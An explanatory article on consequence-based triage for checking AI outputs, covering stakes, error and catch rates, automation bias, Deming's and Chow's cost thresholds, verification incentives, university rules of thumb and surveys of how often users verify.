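# Deciding by stakes when AI outputs need human verification

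## What it means to check AI outputs according to what is at stake

Few people or organisations can check everything they get from AI systems. A common answer is consequence-based triage, which means sorting outputs by how much harm an error would do and checking more where the harm would be greater. Individuals do this informally, and some companies and governments write it into their rules.

An office worker might have to decide whether to check four AI outputs in one day. The first is a birthday message for a colleague, which takes ten seconds to read over. The second is a figure for last year's growth in some market, meant for a slide, and tracing it to its source takes perhaps ten minutes. The third is an answer about whether the firm can leave a supplier's contract early, based on one clause the worker pasted in. Checking it takes a lawyer, or an hour with the rest of the contract.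 The fourth is a command that deletes old files from a full shared drive. Someone who knows how to list the files before deleting them can check it in two minutes, but someone who doesn't know that can't really check it at all.

Most people would accept the message without checking it and, hopefully, pause before running the command. The contract clause is a harder case. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein describes a worker who asks an AI assistant whether a clause is enforceable and gets a confident answer with citations. The worker sees the notice advising a professional check, but skims the answer and sends an email based on it anyway.

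Verification, or checking, means a person trying to find out whether an AI output is right before anyone relies on it. The stakes are the loss that follows if someone acts on a wrong output. The error rate is the share of outputs of a given kind that are wrong, and the catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that a check detects. Suppose an assistant answers 200 contract questions and gets 10 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If a reviewer reads all 200 answers and spots 7 of the wrong ones, the catch rate is 70%, and 3 wrong answers go out. Both rates matter, since AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if you have some way to find the other 10% (Cook, 2025, *Automation and Validation*).

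But outside an experiment, hardly anyone knows their catch rate. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded review, Naito (2026) notes that institutions observe only the errors their reviewers detect. If the reviewer above gets tired and spots 3 bad answers instead of 7, the log contains fewer errors and the assistant appears to have improved.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (2024), a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, treats both as failures. Both matter because a reviewer who rejects every output catches every error but gets no use from the AI. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) accounts for both when screening AI-generated scientific solutions. Its goal is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid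 ones lost below a fixed limit.

Finally, a tier is a class of uses or outputs that all receive the same level of checking. Canada's federal government and the European Union both use tiers in their rules on AI. A smaller example is Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI handles prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from handling new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes of treatment. In the opening phase, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal request.

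### What the stakes consist of

"High stakes" covers several factors that can vary separately. The worker's four outputs differ in how severe the loss would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it, who would bear it and when it would appear.

| Output | Severity if wrong | People affected | Reversibility | Who bears the loss | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday message | Mild embarrassment | One or two | An apology fixes it | The worker | The same day |
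| Figure for a slide | Anything from nothing to a bad investment | Whoever uses the slide | Easy until someone acts on it | Mostly the employer | Months later, or never |
| Contract clause | Money, or a lost legal right | The firm and its supplier | Hard once the firm has given notice | The employer | When a dispute starts |
| Delete command | Lost work | Everyone who kept files there | Depends on the backup | The colleagues whose files they were | At once, or when someone looks for a file |

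Reversibility means how fully, how quickly and how easily someone can undo the effect of an error. It deserves separate treatment because a reversible mistake can still be corrected later. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that organisations require human approval at significant checkpoints in an AI agent's work, such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions". Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, single actions such as running code or sending a message, that AI agents made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and a typical example was sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model, Claude, classified each action in isolation, so the figure doesn't account for a series of individually harmless steps that together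 become irreversible.

Who bears the loss affects who has a reason to check. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the worker and the institution have separate payoffs, and the worker weighs the effort of checking. When the worker spends ten minutes checking a figure and the employer bears the loss if it is wrong, the two can reasonably disagree about whether the check was worthwhile. Contracts and regulators can shift some of the loss. In a second Utah pilot, the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, although the patient would still suffer any physical harm.

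*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* contrasts immediate harms, such as a leak of private information, with gradual ones, such as people losing skills. In *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University asks how quickly anyone can detect an error and how much damage can occur before somebody intervenes. A gradual harm can still be large, and more people may have built on the output by the time it surfaces.

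All of these components depend on how people use the output, not on the text itself. The same growth figure is trivial in a slide that people only glance at and serious in one that a board uses to approve a factory. Microsoft's guidance for product designers, *Decide what to evaluate first*, similarly prioritizes outputs that people use to decide or act, such as a meeting summary that determines next steps. A worker who sorts outputs by stakes is therefore predicting what other people will do with them.

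### Other ways to choose what to check

The most obvious alternative to checking by stakes is checking by likelihood of error. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers a firm that has a limited budget for human validation and many AI-assisted tasks, and doesn't know beforehand which ones the AI does badly. Each human judgment improves the estimate and shows how hard the task is, so the firm can assign the next judgment where it will reduce error most for its cost. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider single answers. Automatic tests that use few resources, such as checking whether a model's repeated answers agree, settle some cases, and a policy determines which of the rest go to more resource-intensive human inspection.

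Sorting outputs by likelihood of error can lead to the opposite choice from sorting them by stakes. If an assistant writes clumsy verse but nearly flawless delete commands, a worker who goes by likelihood of error would proofread the birthday message, while one who goes by stakes alone would inspect every command, even if a thousand in a row were fine. A sensible rule considers likelihood, stakes, and the time and effort a check takes, but these are hard to estimate.

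A uniform rule requires people to check every output of a given kind, whatever its stakes. They don't have to predict how much an output will matter, so they can't get that prediction wrong. But checking everything takes time, and much of that time goes to outputs that were right or didn't matter.

Checking a random sample takes less work but serves a different purpose. A competent reviewer who checks 10% of outputs at random can estimate the error rate but will miss about nine in ten errors. Sampling therefore protects future users as a group better than it protects any one of them. Its one advantage over triage is that it reaches outputs everyone assumed were harmless.

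Real schemes mix these methods. One example is Nolla Health's acne pilot, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's own account. The pilot starts with a uniform rule that two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. The sample is chosen without regard to stakes, and the side-effect rule responds to them only once the harm has begun.

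To move up a stage, the company must show 95% agreement between the AI and physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. These thresholds are weaker than they sound. Even if 500 patients have no serious event, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170, at the usual 95% confidence. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own view may also agree with it partly because they saw it first.

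### Where a person can step in

How much a check can achieve also depends on when the person acts. A person may make the decision with AI help, as the worker does with the contract clause, or may approve or refuse what the AI proposes before it takes effect. The AI may also act on its own while a person monitors the results and intervenes when something looks wrong. In that case the output has already had its effect when the person sees it, so the person can only repair the damage as far as the effect is reversible.

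Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, tie these arrangements to risk. For medium and high risk they assign a "human in the loop", who gives feedback in real time, and for low risk a "human on the loop", who supervises a system running by itself. They use "human in command" for keeping ultimate authority with people, even when a system runs autonomously. One of their low-risk examples is a system that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and flags the cases it can't handle, including those of uncertain seriousness. The AI then does much of the triage, so a serious case that it confidently classifies as minor may never reach a person.

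Requiring human approval before an AI's output takes effect gets harder to sustain as the work gets longer, though it looks like the safest arrangement. In Anthropic's data, humans were involved in some form in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also lists ways a workflow can include a person and still fail: the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it.

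### Why checking is scarce, and why it fades

Naito puts the capacity problem in one line. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time that a proper review of one output takes, and C the reviewers' available time. Proper review of everything requires

V × L ≤ C.

A reviewer who has six hours to check 100 outputs, at ten minutes each, can check 36 of them properly or give each one under four minutes. Naito cites research on patent offices as evidence of what happens when reviewers spend less time on each item. When promotions cut the hours that examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less valid. If the load grows by 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double a fixed capacity offsets only 2.6 years of growth. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the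 argument to places where anyone may submit work, such as patent offices, courts and journals. A hospital whose own staff use a diagnostic tool controls its caseload and may well keep up.

The effort per check also varies. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that it rises ever more steeply as the check gets deeper. A first look is enough to catch glaring errors, but going further means redoing the calculation or calling an expert. Some problems, though not the worker's contract clause, are exceptions because, as Cook notes, verifying a solution often takes far less computation than finding it.

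The other limit on checking is attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and to discount evidence against it. Complacency, a related tendency, is monitoring a system less carefully, especially when other tasks compete for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments that long predates chatbots, found both tendencies in novices and experts. Automation bias led people to miss problems and to take wrong actions, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

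*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't carry over to a clinic, because the AI was simulated and its 30% error rate was high. A more accurate system would make fewer errors, but radiologists would not necessarily be more alert to them. Naito points to research in which people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

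### Three assumptions

Consequence-based triage promises to spend scarce attention where it does the most good. For that to happen, three things have to be true.

People must be able to see the stakes in advance. They usually can with the delete command, but they may not with the slide figure, whose stakes are hidden because they depend on a meeting the worker won't attend. Stakes can also be delayed, as when a wrong reading of the contract has no effect until the firm tries to leave.

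People must also check more when they believe the stakes are high, and that can't be assumed. Stein's worker knew that the question was a legal one and had a warning on the screen, but still sent the email. Important work also often comes with a deadline, which puts pressure on people to check less.

Checking according to stakes also works only if more checking catches more errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recommends spending scarce attention on verification where errors have serious consequences, because people have been shown to add value there. But it also reports that unstructured human review of a stronger system makes results worse and creates false assurance. Both claims can be true if the reviewer's method and competence matter more than the time spent. If the worker doesn't know what a sound answer looks like, an extra hour on the contract clause could just make them more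 confident in a wrong one.

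## The arithmetic of when a check is worth its cost

Whether half an hour on the contract clause is worth spending depends on four numbers. Let p be the error rate, q the catch rate, L the loss that catching an error avoids, and c the cost of the check, which is mostly the reviewer's time. (L is an amount of money here, whereas in Naito's inequality it was reviewing time.) If nobody checks, each output costs p × L on average. A check prevents the share q of that loss, so it is worth doing when

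p × q × L > c.

Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers about contract clauses are wrong and acting on a wrong one costs the firm $50,000. The worker isn't a lawyer and, spending half an hour on each answer, would spot only 30% of the wrong ones. Each check then saves 0.02 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $300 on average. If half an hour of the worker's time costs $30, the check is easily worth it.

Dividing both sides by qL gives the break-even error rate, c/(qL). For the clause it is $30/(0.3 × $50,000), or 0.2%. This form is often more useful because the worker only needs to know whether the error rate is above 0.2%, not its exact value. The break-even rate is higher when a mistake costs less to reverse. If the firm could withdraw a mistaken notice for $5,000, L would fall to $5,000 and the break-even rate would rise to 2%, so the check would only just pay for itself.

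So far the reviewer has only missed errors. If they also overturn a share r of the correct outputs, at a cost of M each, the condition becomes

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × r × M.

If the worker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, and each time the firm loses $5,000 by staying with a supplier it could have left, the average check costs $245 more, which is eight times the cost of the worker's time. The break-even error rate becomes (c + rM)/(qL + rM), or about 1.8%, barely below the assistant's actual 2%. As an assistant gets more accurate, the worker catches fewer errors and wrongly rejects more correct answers.

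### Deming's rule for inspecting parts

Manufacturers had to decide what to inspect long before AI. In *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming considers a factory that builds a supplier's parts into a product. A share p of the parts are bad. Inspecting a part costs k₁, and finding a good replacement for a bad one costs k. If a bad part gets through, the finished assembly fails its test, and taking it apart, repairing it and retesting it costs k₂.

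If the factory inspects every part, it pays k₁ + pk per part. If it inspects none, it pays p(k₂ + k). The replacement cost pk is the same in both cases, so only k₁ and pk₂ need comparing. The factory should inspect everything if p is above k₁/k₂ and nothing if p is below it. Ignoring replacements, inspecting a random fraction f costs fk₁ + (1 − f)pk₂ per part. This is linear in f, so the cost is lowest at either f = 0 or f = 1.

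Deming describes a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. About 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were bad. A test cost 30 cents and a later repair cost 100 times as much, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1 in 100 circuits were bad. The firm was wasting 29.6 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, which was almost 10% of the set's manufacturing cost.

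The rule rests on several assumptions:

- The factory is deciding about one kind of part at a time.
- It tests the finished product before shipping it.
- A bad part always makes the product fail, and a good part never does.
- Replacement parts are available.
- The supplier's process is steady enough for past defect rates to predict future ones.

The comparison also assumes that inspection finds every bad part, so q is 1. That assumption matters in another of Deming's examples, from a bank, where checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500. The break-even rate was therefore 1 error in 2,000 transactions. The department made at least one error per 1,000, so Deming recommended checking every transaction. But he also remarks that a checker in this kind of work may find only half the errors, or two-thirds at best. If q is one half, the break-even rate doubles to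 1 in 1,000, and at that error rate checking saves no more than it costs. Deming preferred to have two people do critical work separately and have a machine compare their results.

AI outputs often lack the final test too. In the factory, k₂ is a repair bill because the test catches the failure before a customer does. No such test comes between the worker's email about the contract and the firm's decision to leave. Deming recognised that some defects, such as those in chrome plating, can stay hidden until a customer finds them months later. He also thought it was impossible to estimate how much business a company loses through unhappy customers. Later sections describe AI errors whose losses nobody could have estimated in advance.

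The assumption that the process is steady may be the hardest to meet. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality and inspection in manufacturing, calls it critical because the criterion doesn't cover batches made while the process is out of control. He found that full inspection saved money in the factory cases that met the criterion for it, but in several of them quality didn't improve enough for inspection to stop. When an AI provider replaces its model, the user in effect has a new supplier, and the old error rate may no longer apply.

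When quality swings unpredictably around the break-even rate, Deming recommends rules by Joyce Orsini that use only the ratio of the two costs. If a passed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory inspects everything. If it costs less than 10 times as much, the factory inspects nothing. In between, the factory tests 200 items from each batch and screens the rest if any of the 200 is bad. Orsini's rules are close to consequence-based triage, and they suggest that such triage makes most sense when nobody can predict the error rate, because the stakes and the cost of checking may then be the only information available.

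### Chow's rule for classifiers

In 1970 C. K. Chow derived a similar threshold for classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of several classes. Chow's classifier can also reject an input, or decline to classify it, and someone else can then handle it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the model as having one cost for misclassifying and another for rejecting. The best strategy is to reject whenever the expected loss from classifying exceeds the cost of rejecting.

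*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes. Suppose an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. The classifier predicts "positive" if the probability of positive is above 0.8, predicts "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same prediction because both are above 0.8.

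*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) explains that if correct answers also have a cost, the threshold depends on the ratio (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c), where w_r is the cost of rejecting, w_c the cost of being correct and w_e the cost of erring. When being correct costs nothing, the ratio is w_r/w_e, which has the same form as Deming's k₁/k₂.

Deming applies one average error rate to a whole stream of parts, while Chow uses a separate probability for each input. Chow's approach lets a classifier send only its doubtful cases to a person, but it requires much better information. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated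 probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

High stakes make those errors more serious. With a $30 check and a $50,000 loss, Chow's rule exempts an answer about the contract only if it is at least 99.94% likely to be correct. If the assistant reports 99.95% confidence but the true figure is 98%, the answer will skip a check it should have had.

Chow also gives rejection a fixed cost, whatever happens to the input afterwards. If a person handles the rejected cases and misses some errors, the expected cost of rejecting is c + (1 − q) × p × L. The expected cost of accepting the answer is p × L, so rejecting is better when p × q × L > c, the same condition as before.

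### Why the highest stakes don't always come first

The basic rule applies to each check separately, but a worker with limited time has to choose between checks that are all worth doing. Suppose the worker has 30 minutes before a meeting and still has one contract clause and ten slide figures to check.

| Output | Error rate (p) | Loss (L) | Catch rate (q) | Minutes per check | Expected saving per check | Saving per minute |
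|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | 2% | $50,000 | 0.3 | 30 | $300 | $10 |
| Each slide figure | 10% | $2,000 | 0.95 | 2 | $190 | $95 |

Someone who decides by stakes alone checks the clause first, because its possible loss is 25 times as large. That check takes the whole half hour and saves $300 on average, while checking the ten figures takes 20 minutes and saves an average of $1,900. Checking the clause is a much worse use of the time because its error rate is low, the worker isn't good at spotting errors in it, and the check is slow. Even a lawyer who caught every error would save only $1,000 in the same half hour. At the worker's catch rate, the possible loss from the clause would have to be about $317,000 for checking it to save as much as checking the figures.

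In general, the worker should rank checks by pqL/c, the expected saving per unit of cost, and work down the list until time runs out. This gives the best result if doing part of a check brings a proportionate part of its benefit, and it works well if each check takes a small share of the available time. Otherwise it can fail. If there were one slide figure instead of ten, the ranking would put the figure first and leave 28 minutes, too little for the clause. The worker would save $190, when checking the clause instead would have saved $300.

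The example also assumes that each wrong figure causes its own $2,000 loss. If all ten figures are used in one decision, and any error in them leads to the same single loss, checking them saves about $1,200 in total, which is still four times what checking the clause saves.

Averages can also mislead, because they treat a 2% chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000. A small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $50,000 has good reason to consider the 2% risk worse and to check the clause first. Since half an hour costs only $30, the best solution might be to postpone the meeting by 20 minutes and check everything.

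### When the worker and the employer want different amounts of checking

The worker in the example chooses only whether to check the AI's output, while *Delegation and Verification Under AI* considers a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to AI.

A worker who delegates also chooses how hard to check, an effort s between 0 and 1. The catch rate depends on that effort, so the model writes it as φ(s). It is zero without effort and rises more and more slowly as effort increases. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand, and may get it wrong themselves. Let a be the chance that the AI succeeds and w the chance that the worker does. A delegated task then succeeds with probability

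a + (1 − a) × φ(s) × w.

The worker gains b from success, loses ℓ from failure, and pays C to do or redo the task by hand. Checking costs v(s). The net benefit of checking is therefore

(1 − a) × [(b + ℓ) × w − C] × φ(s) − v(s).

This expands p × q × L − c. The AI's error rate is 1 − a, the catch rate is φ(s), and the part in square brackets is the avoidable loss, which accounts for the effort of redoing the task and the chance of failing again. The worker increases s until a little more checking would bring no net gain.

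The institution does the same calculation with its own numbers. It usually gains more from success and loses more from failure, and it bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort, so it wants at least as much checking as the worker chooses, and usually more. But it sees only the outcome of the task, so it can't simply require that level.

The paper's illustrative parameters show how large the gap can be. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth +8 to the worker and +14 to the institution, and a failure is worth −6 to the worker and −12 to the institution. The institution also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. The table applies the paper's formulas to three workers who are equally fast at the task (efficiency 0.6 on the paper's scale) but differ in how well they check. All three prefer to delegate.

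| Checking skill | Effort the worker chooses | Errors caught | Errors caught at full effort | Institution's gain over manual work | The same gain at full effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0% | 23% | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 8% | 29% | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 42% | 50% | +0.6 | +1.0 |

The institution would want full effort from every checker, but the least skilled one does no checking, because even the first minutes take more effort than they are worth to that worker. With either of the two weaker checkers, the institution would be better off without the AI, even if the checker tried as hard as possible. The workers in the model are fully rational and know how good the AI is, so these results don't depend on laziness or automation bias. If workers overestimate the AI, they delegate more, and the institution loses in more cases.

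Better AI can make this worse. A faster worker, with an efficiency of 0.8, who can't spot the AI's errors will do the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. At 70%, they delegate without checking. Compared with manual work, this raises the worker's payoff by 0.3 and lowers the institution's by 1.0. The change is sudden because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated, so they delegate either everything or nothing.

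If the institution can observe checking, it can reward workers for doing it. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the least skilled worker in the table starts to check but still catches only about 5% of errors. Training that worker to check better would probably help more. In the paper's comparison of two kinds of training, improving a worker's checking is usually a cheaper way to reach the institution's standard than making the worker faster.

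The paper also applies the model to 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone. From these figures, the paper estimates that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, even though working with the AI still took about two-thirds as long as working without it. The estimate is an illustration based on one person's data, and it depends on the model's assumption that the clinician delegated every case. The section on permission prompts in a coding agent covers catch rates that researchers measured directly.

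### Losses that fall on other people

Neither payoff in the model includes the patient. More generally, whether p × q × L > c depends on whose losses L includes.

Suppose an insurer's AI assistant tells customers whether their policy covers a treatment. It is wrong 1% of the time, and each wrong answer costs the insurer $100 and the customer $10,000. A $5 check that catches half the errors saves the insurer an average of 50 cents, so an insurer that counts only its own losses won't run it. The check is clearly worthwhile if the customer's losses are included, because the average saving rises to $50.50.

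Negligence law can make the insurer take the customer's loss into account. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to people who oversee AI. For the insurer, B is $5 and P × L is $100, so skipping the check looks negligent. But liability only changes the insurer's decision if injured customers can make successful claims. If one in twenty recovers the loss, the check saves the insurer $3 on average, which is still less than the $5 it costs.

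The formula also leaves out the catch rate, q, which is only right if the precaution always works. That is a reasonable simplification for a precaution that nearly always does, but a poor one for human review of AI. Htin gives the example of a tool that finds tumours from pixel patterns no doctor can see, and argues that B "approaches infinity" when the law requires a doctor to verify it. It may be clearer to say that q is close to zero, because the doctor can spend an hour checking, at moderate cost, and still learn nothing about whether the tool is right.

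P is also uncertain, because companies keep their records of many AI failures private. Courts may then infer from the accident itself that someone was careless. Htin proposes mandatory reporting of major failures and near misses, which would give courts and insurers a better estimate of P. He also wants developers to bear more of the duty, on the principle that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should be liable for it. A developer can sometimes fix a fault once for less than its customers would collectively spend looking for the resulting errors.

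### The cost of sorting

This arithmetic assumes that the worker already knows the stakes of each output. They often have to read the output to learn them, and by then they have done part of the check.

Let g be the time it takes to sort one output, c the time it takes to check one, and h the share of outputs the worker then checks. Triage takes g + hc per output and checking everything takes c, so triage saves time only if g is less than (1 − h) × c. Suppose 100 outputs need ten minutes each to check, and 20 of them are important. If sorting takes three minutes per output, triage takes 500 minutes instead of 1,000. If sorting takes eight minutes, triage takes the same 1,000 minutes as checking everything and still leaves 80 outputs unchecked.

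Mistakes in sorting outputs by importance also reduce the catch rate. If the worker recognises 80% of the important outputs and catches 70% of the errors in those, they catch only 56% of the errors that matter.

Naito describes the related effort of working out what kind of statement an output contains. Someone reading a thermometer already knows that the number is a temperature, but a reader of AI text must first decide whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion, a story or a calculation, since each needs a different kind of check. Naito argues that this effort doesn't fall as models become more accurate, because a general-purpose model can still produce all of these. He also expects it to rise when readers don't know where a statement came from, though nobody has measured by how much.

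The usual way to spend less time sorting is to sort uses instead of individual outputs. A firm can decide once that a lawyer checks all answers to contract questions and that nobody checks birthday messages. That takes almost no time per output, but it misses the rare birthday message that contains a promise the firm will have to keep. The firm could also let an AI sort the outputs, but then somebody has to check a sample of those it labelled harmless.

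### Sampling the outputs that nobody checks

Once a firm stops checking a tier, it stops learning how often that tier's outputs are wrong. Deming warned that a decision not to inspect shouldn't leave a factory uninformed. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality control, similarly advises inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is still steady.

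A firm can estimate the error rate in the unchecked tier by having a reviewer check a random sample of its AI outputs. The sample has to be random because a worker who picks whatever looks odd will tend to overestimate the error rate and miss the errors that look normal. If the reviewer checks 200 outputs and finds 6 errors, the rate of detected errors is 3%. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the true error rate is about 3%/0.7, or 4.3%. To learn the catch rate, the firm can have an expert redo part of the sample from scratch, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds.

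Deming shows that when a process is steady, you can't use the number of bad parts in a sample to work out which batches contain the rest. The firm therefore can't use a sample to decide which unread outputs to go back and check, but it can use repeated samples to detect when the average changes.

Sampling can also show whether the firm was right to stop checking, even if the firm doesn't know p and q separately. Checking is a waste if the rate of detected errors, p × q, is below c/L. When a random sample of n outputs contains no detected errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below c/L, it needs about 3L/c checks with no detected errors, which in total cost three times the loss from a single error.

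For a birthday message that takes $1 of someone's time to check and would cause $20 worth of embarrassment if wrong, that means 60 clean checks. For the contract clause, it means 5,000 clean checks costing $150,000 in total, and the firm would have to start again whenever the provider changed the model.

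## Rules of thumb for individual users, and how often users check

Few people will estimate four numbers before they use a chatbot's answer, so a rule of thumb is more realistic. Several universities have copied or adapted one by Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer who works on AI and data policy. He drew it as a flowchart in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. UNESCO reprinted the flowchart in a quick start guide to ChatGPT for higher education, and Royal Roads University in Canada took its copy from that guide.

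The flowchart's title is "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?" ACU's *AI basics*, a guide for students at the Australian Catholic University, sets out its three questions in words:

1. Does it matter if the output is true? If not, ChatGPT is safe to use.
2. Do you have the expertise to verify that the output is accurate? If not, ChatGPT is unsafe to use.
3. Are you "able and willing to take full responsibility (legal, moral, etc.)" for any errors you miss? If not, ChatGPT is unsafe to use.

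Someone who answers yes to all three may use ChatGPT, but should "verify each output word and sentence for accuracy and common sense".

This is consequence-based triage with only two tiers, no checking and complete checking, plus a class of tasks for which people shouldn't use ChatGPT at all. Users pick the tier before seeing any output, based on what they know about the task. The flowchart reduces the previous section's loss L and catch rate q to yes-or-no questions, and leaves out the error rate and the cost of a check. Leaving out the error rate is reasonable, since users rarely know it. But because the flowchart treats the loss as a yes or no, a minor figure on an internal slide gets the same word-by-word check as a figure that a board will use to approve a factory.

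### Three tasks on the flowchart

The office worker from the first section can apply the flowchart to three of the four outputs. It hardly matters whether a birthday message is true, so under the flowchart ChatGPT is safe to use without a check, which seems right.

Under the flowchart, ChatGPT is unsafe for the contract clause because the truth matters and the worker isn't a lawyer. Following it would have stopped Stein's worker from sending the email. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the worker's half-hour check still leaves an expected loss of $700 per answer. A lack of expertise is therefore a good reason to stop, not just to spend longer checking. However, the flowchart is stricter than it needs to be, because it has no path for someone who can't check the answer but knows a lawyer who can.

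The rule of thumb handles the delete command badly. A command isn't true or false, so a worker who takes the first question literally will answer no and conclude that ChatGPT is safe to use. Yet of the three outputs, only the delete command could destroy other people's work within seconds. A worker who reads "true" as "correct" will do better and go on to ask whether they know how to list the files first, but a rule of thumb shouldn't depend on that reading.

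In a blog post about the flowchart, Purgathofer makes the same objection to the first question, using the example of a song that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Nick Cave. The song is neither right nor wrong, though it is probably bad. The objection matters more for commands, plans or code, because a bad song does little harm. "What happens if the output is wrong?" would be a better first question, since it applies to all three of the worker's tasks.

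Purgathofer also doubts that anyone can take full responsibility for an output. The question does at least discourage people from blaming the AI afterwards, and Purgathofer agrees that they shouldn't. But accepting blame doesn't reduce the harm. The worker may accept responsibility for deleting a colleague's files and still be unable to recover them, and few employees could repay $50,000 for a mistake about a contract.

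Some universities that adapted the flowchart weakened its instruction to check more than any other part. Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel?* keeps the three questions, but someone who answers yes to all of them learns only that they may use a chatbot. The version from Åbo Akademi in Finland, *Safe use of AI tools in a university environment* (2023), adds questions about types of data and compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For outputs that matter, Rouleau-Dick, Eriksson and colleagues ask for "heightened attention" to inaccuracies, which is much vaguer than checking every sentence. Their wording is easier to follow, and perhaps closer to what people would do anyway, but a user could comply by reading a little more slowly, without verifying anything.

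### What other public advice adds

Marwala's questions about how quickly an error would be noticed and how much damage it would do in the meantime work much better for the delete command. The command does all its damage at once and people may not notice for weeks, so it clearly needs a check beforehand. The same questions reveal the risk in the slide figure only if the worker knows who will use the slide. They also take more foresight than Tiulkanov's.

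Individuals can also borrow from the IMDA's advice to organisations and stop before doing anything they can't undo. To do this, they need to understand the action but not know everyone it might affect. This rule would catch the delete command. It would apply to the contract clause only when the firm was about to give notice, by which time several people might have planned around the wrong answer.

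The University of Graz asks students who want to use AI in their writing to consider what the purpose is, whether the course permits it, how to document it, which tool suits the task and how they could do the step without AI. None of these questions is about the consequences of an error, but two of them still help with checking. A student who could do the step alone can better judge the output, and documenting the use of AI lets other readers decide how carefully to check.

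Very little of this advice explains how to check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which people responded well to reminders to verify results and badly to general statements that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. Some wanted more detail, including one who wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check".

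### What users say they do

Most users say they check some outputs and not others. How many say they always check depends heavily on how researchers ask.

In May 2025, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and asked those who used generative AI an open question about whether they checked its results. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they rarely or never checked. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the same month of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. The survey asked how often they took each of seven steps, such as looking for more information online or reading the sources the AI gave. Fourteen people, or 1.4%, said they always verified responses, and 39 said they never did. In *Calibrated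 Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), by contrast, 38% of participants said they always verified and 51% said they did so selectively.

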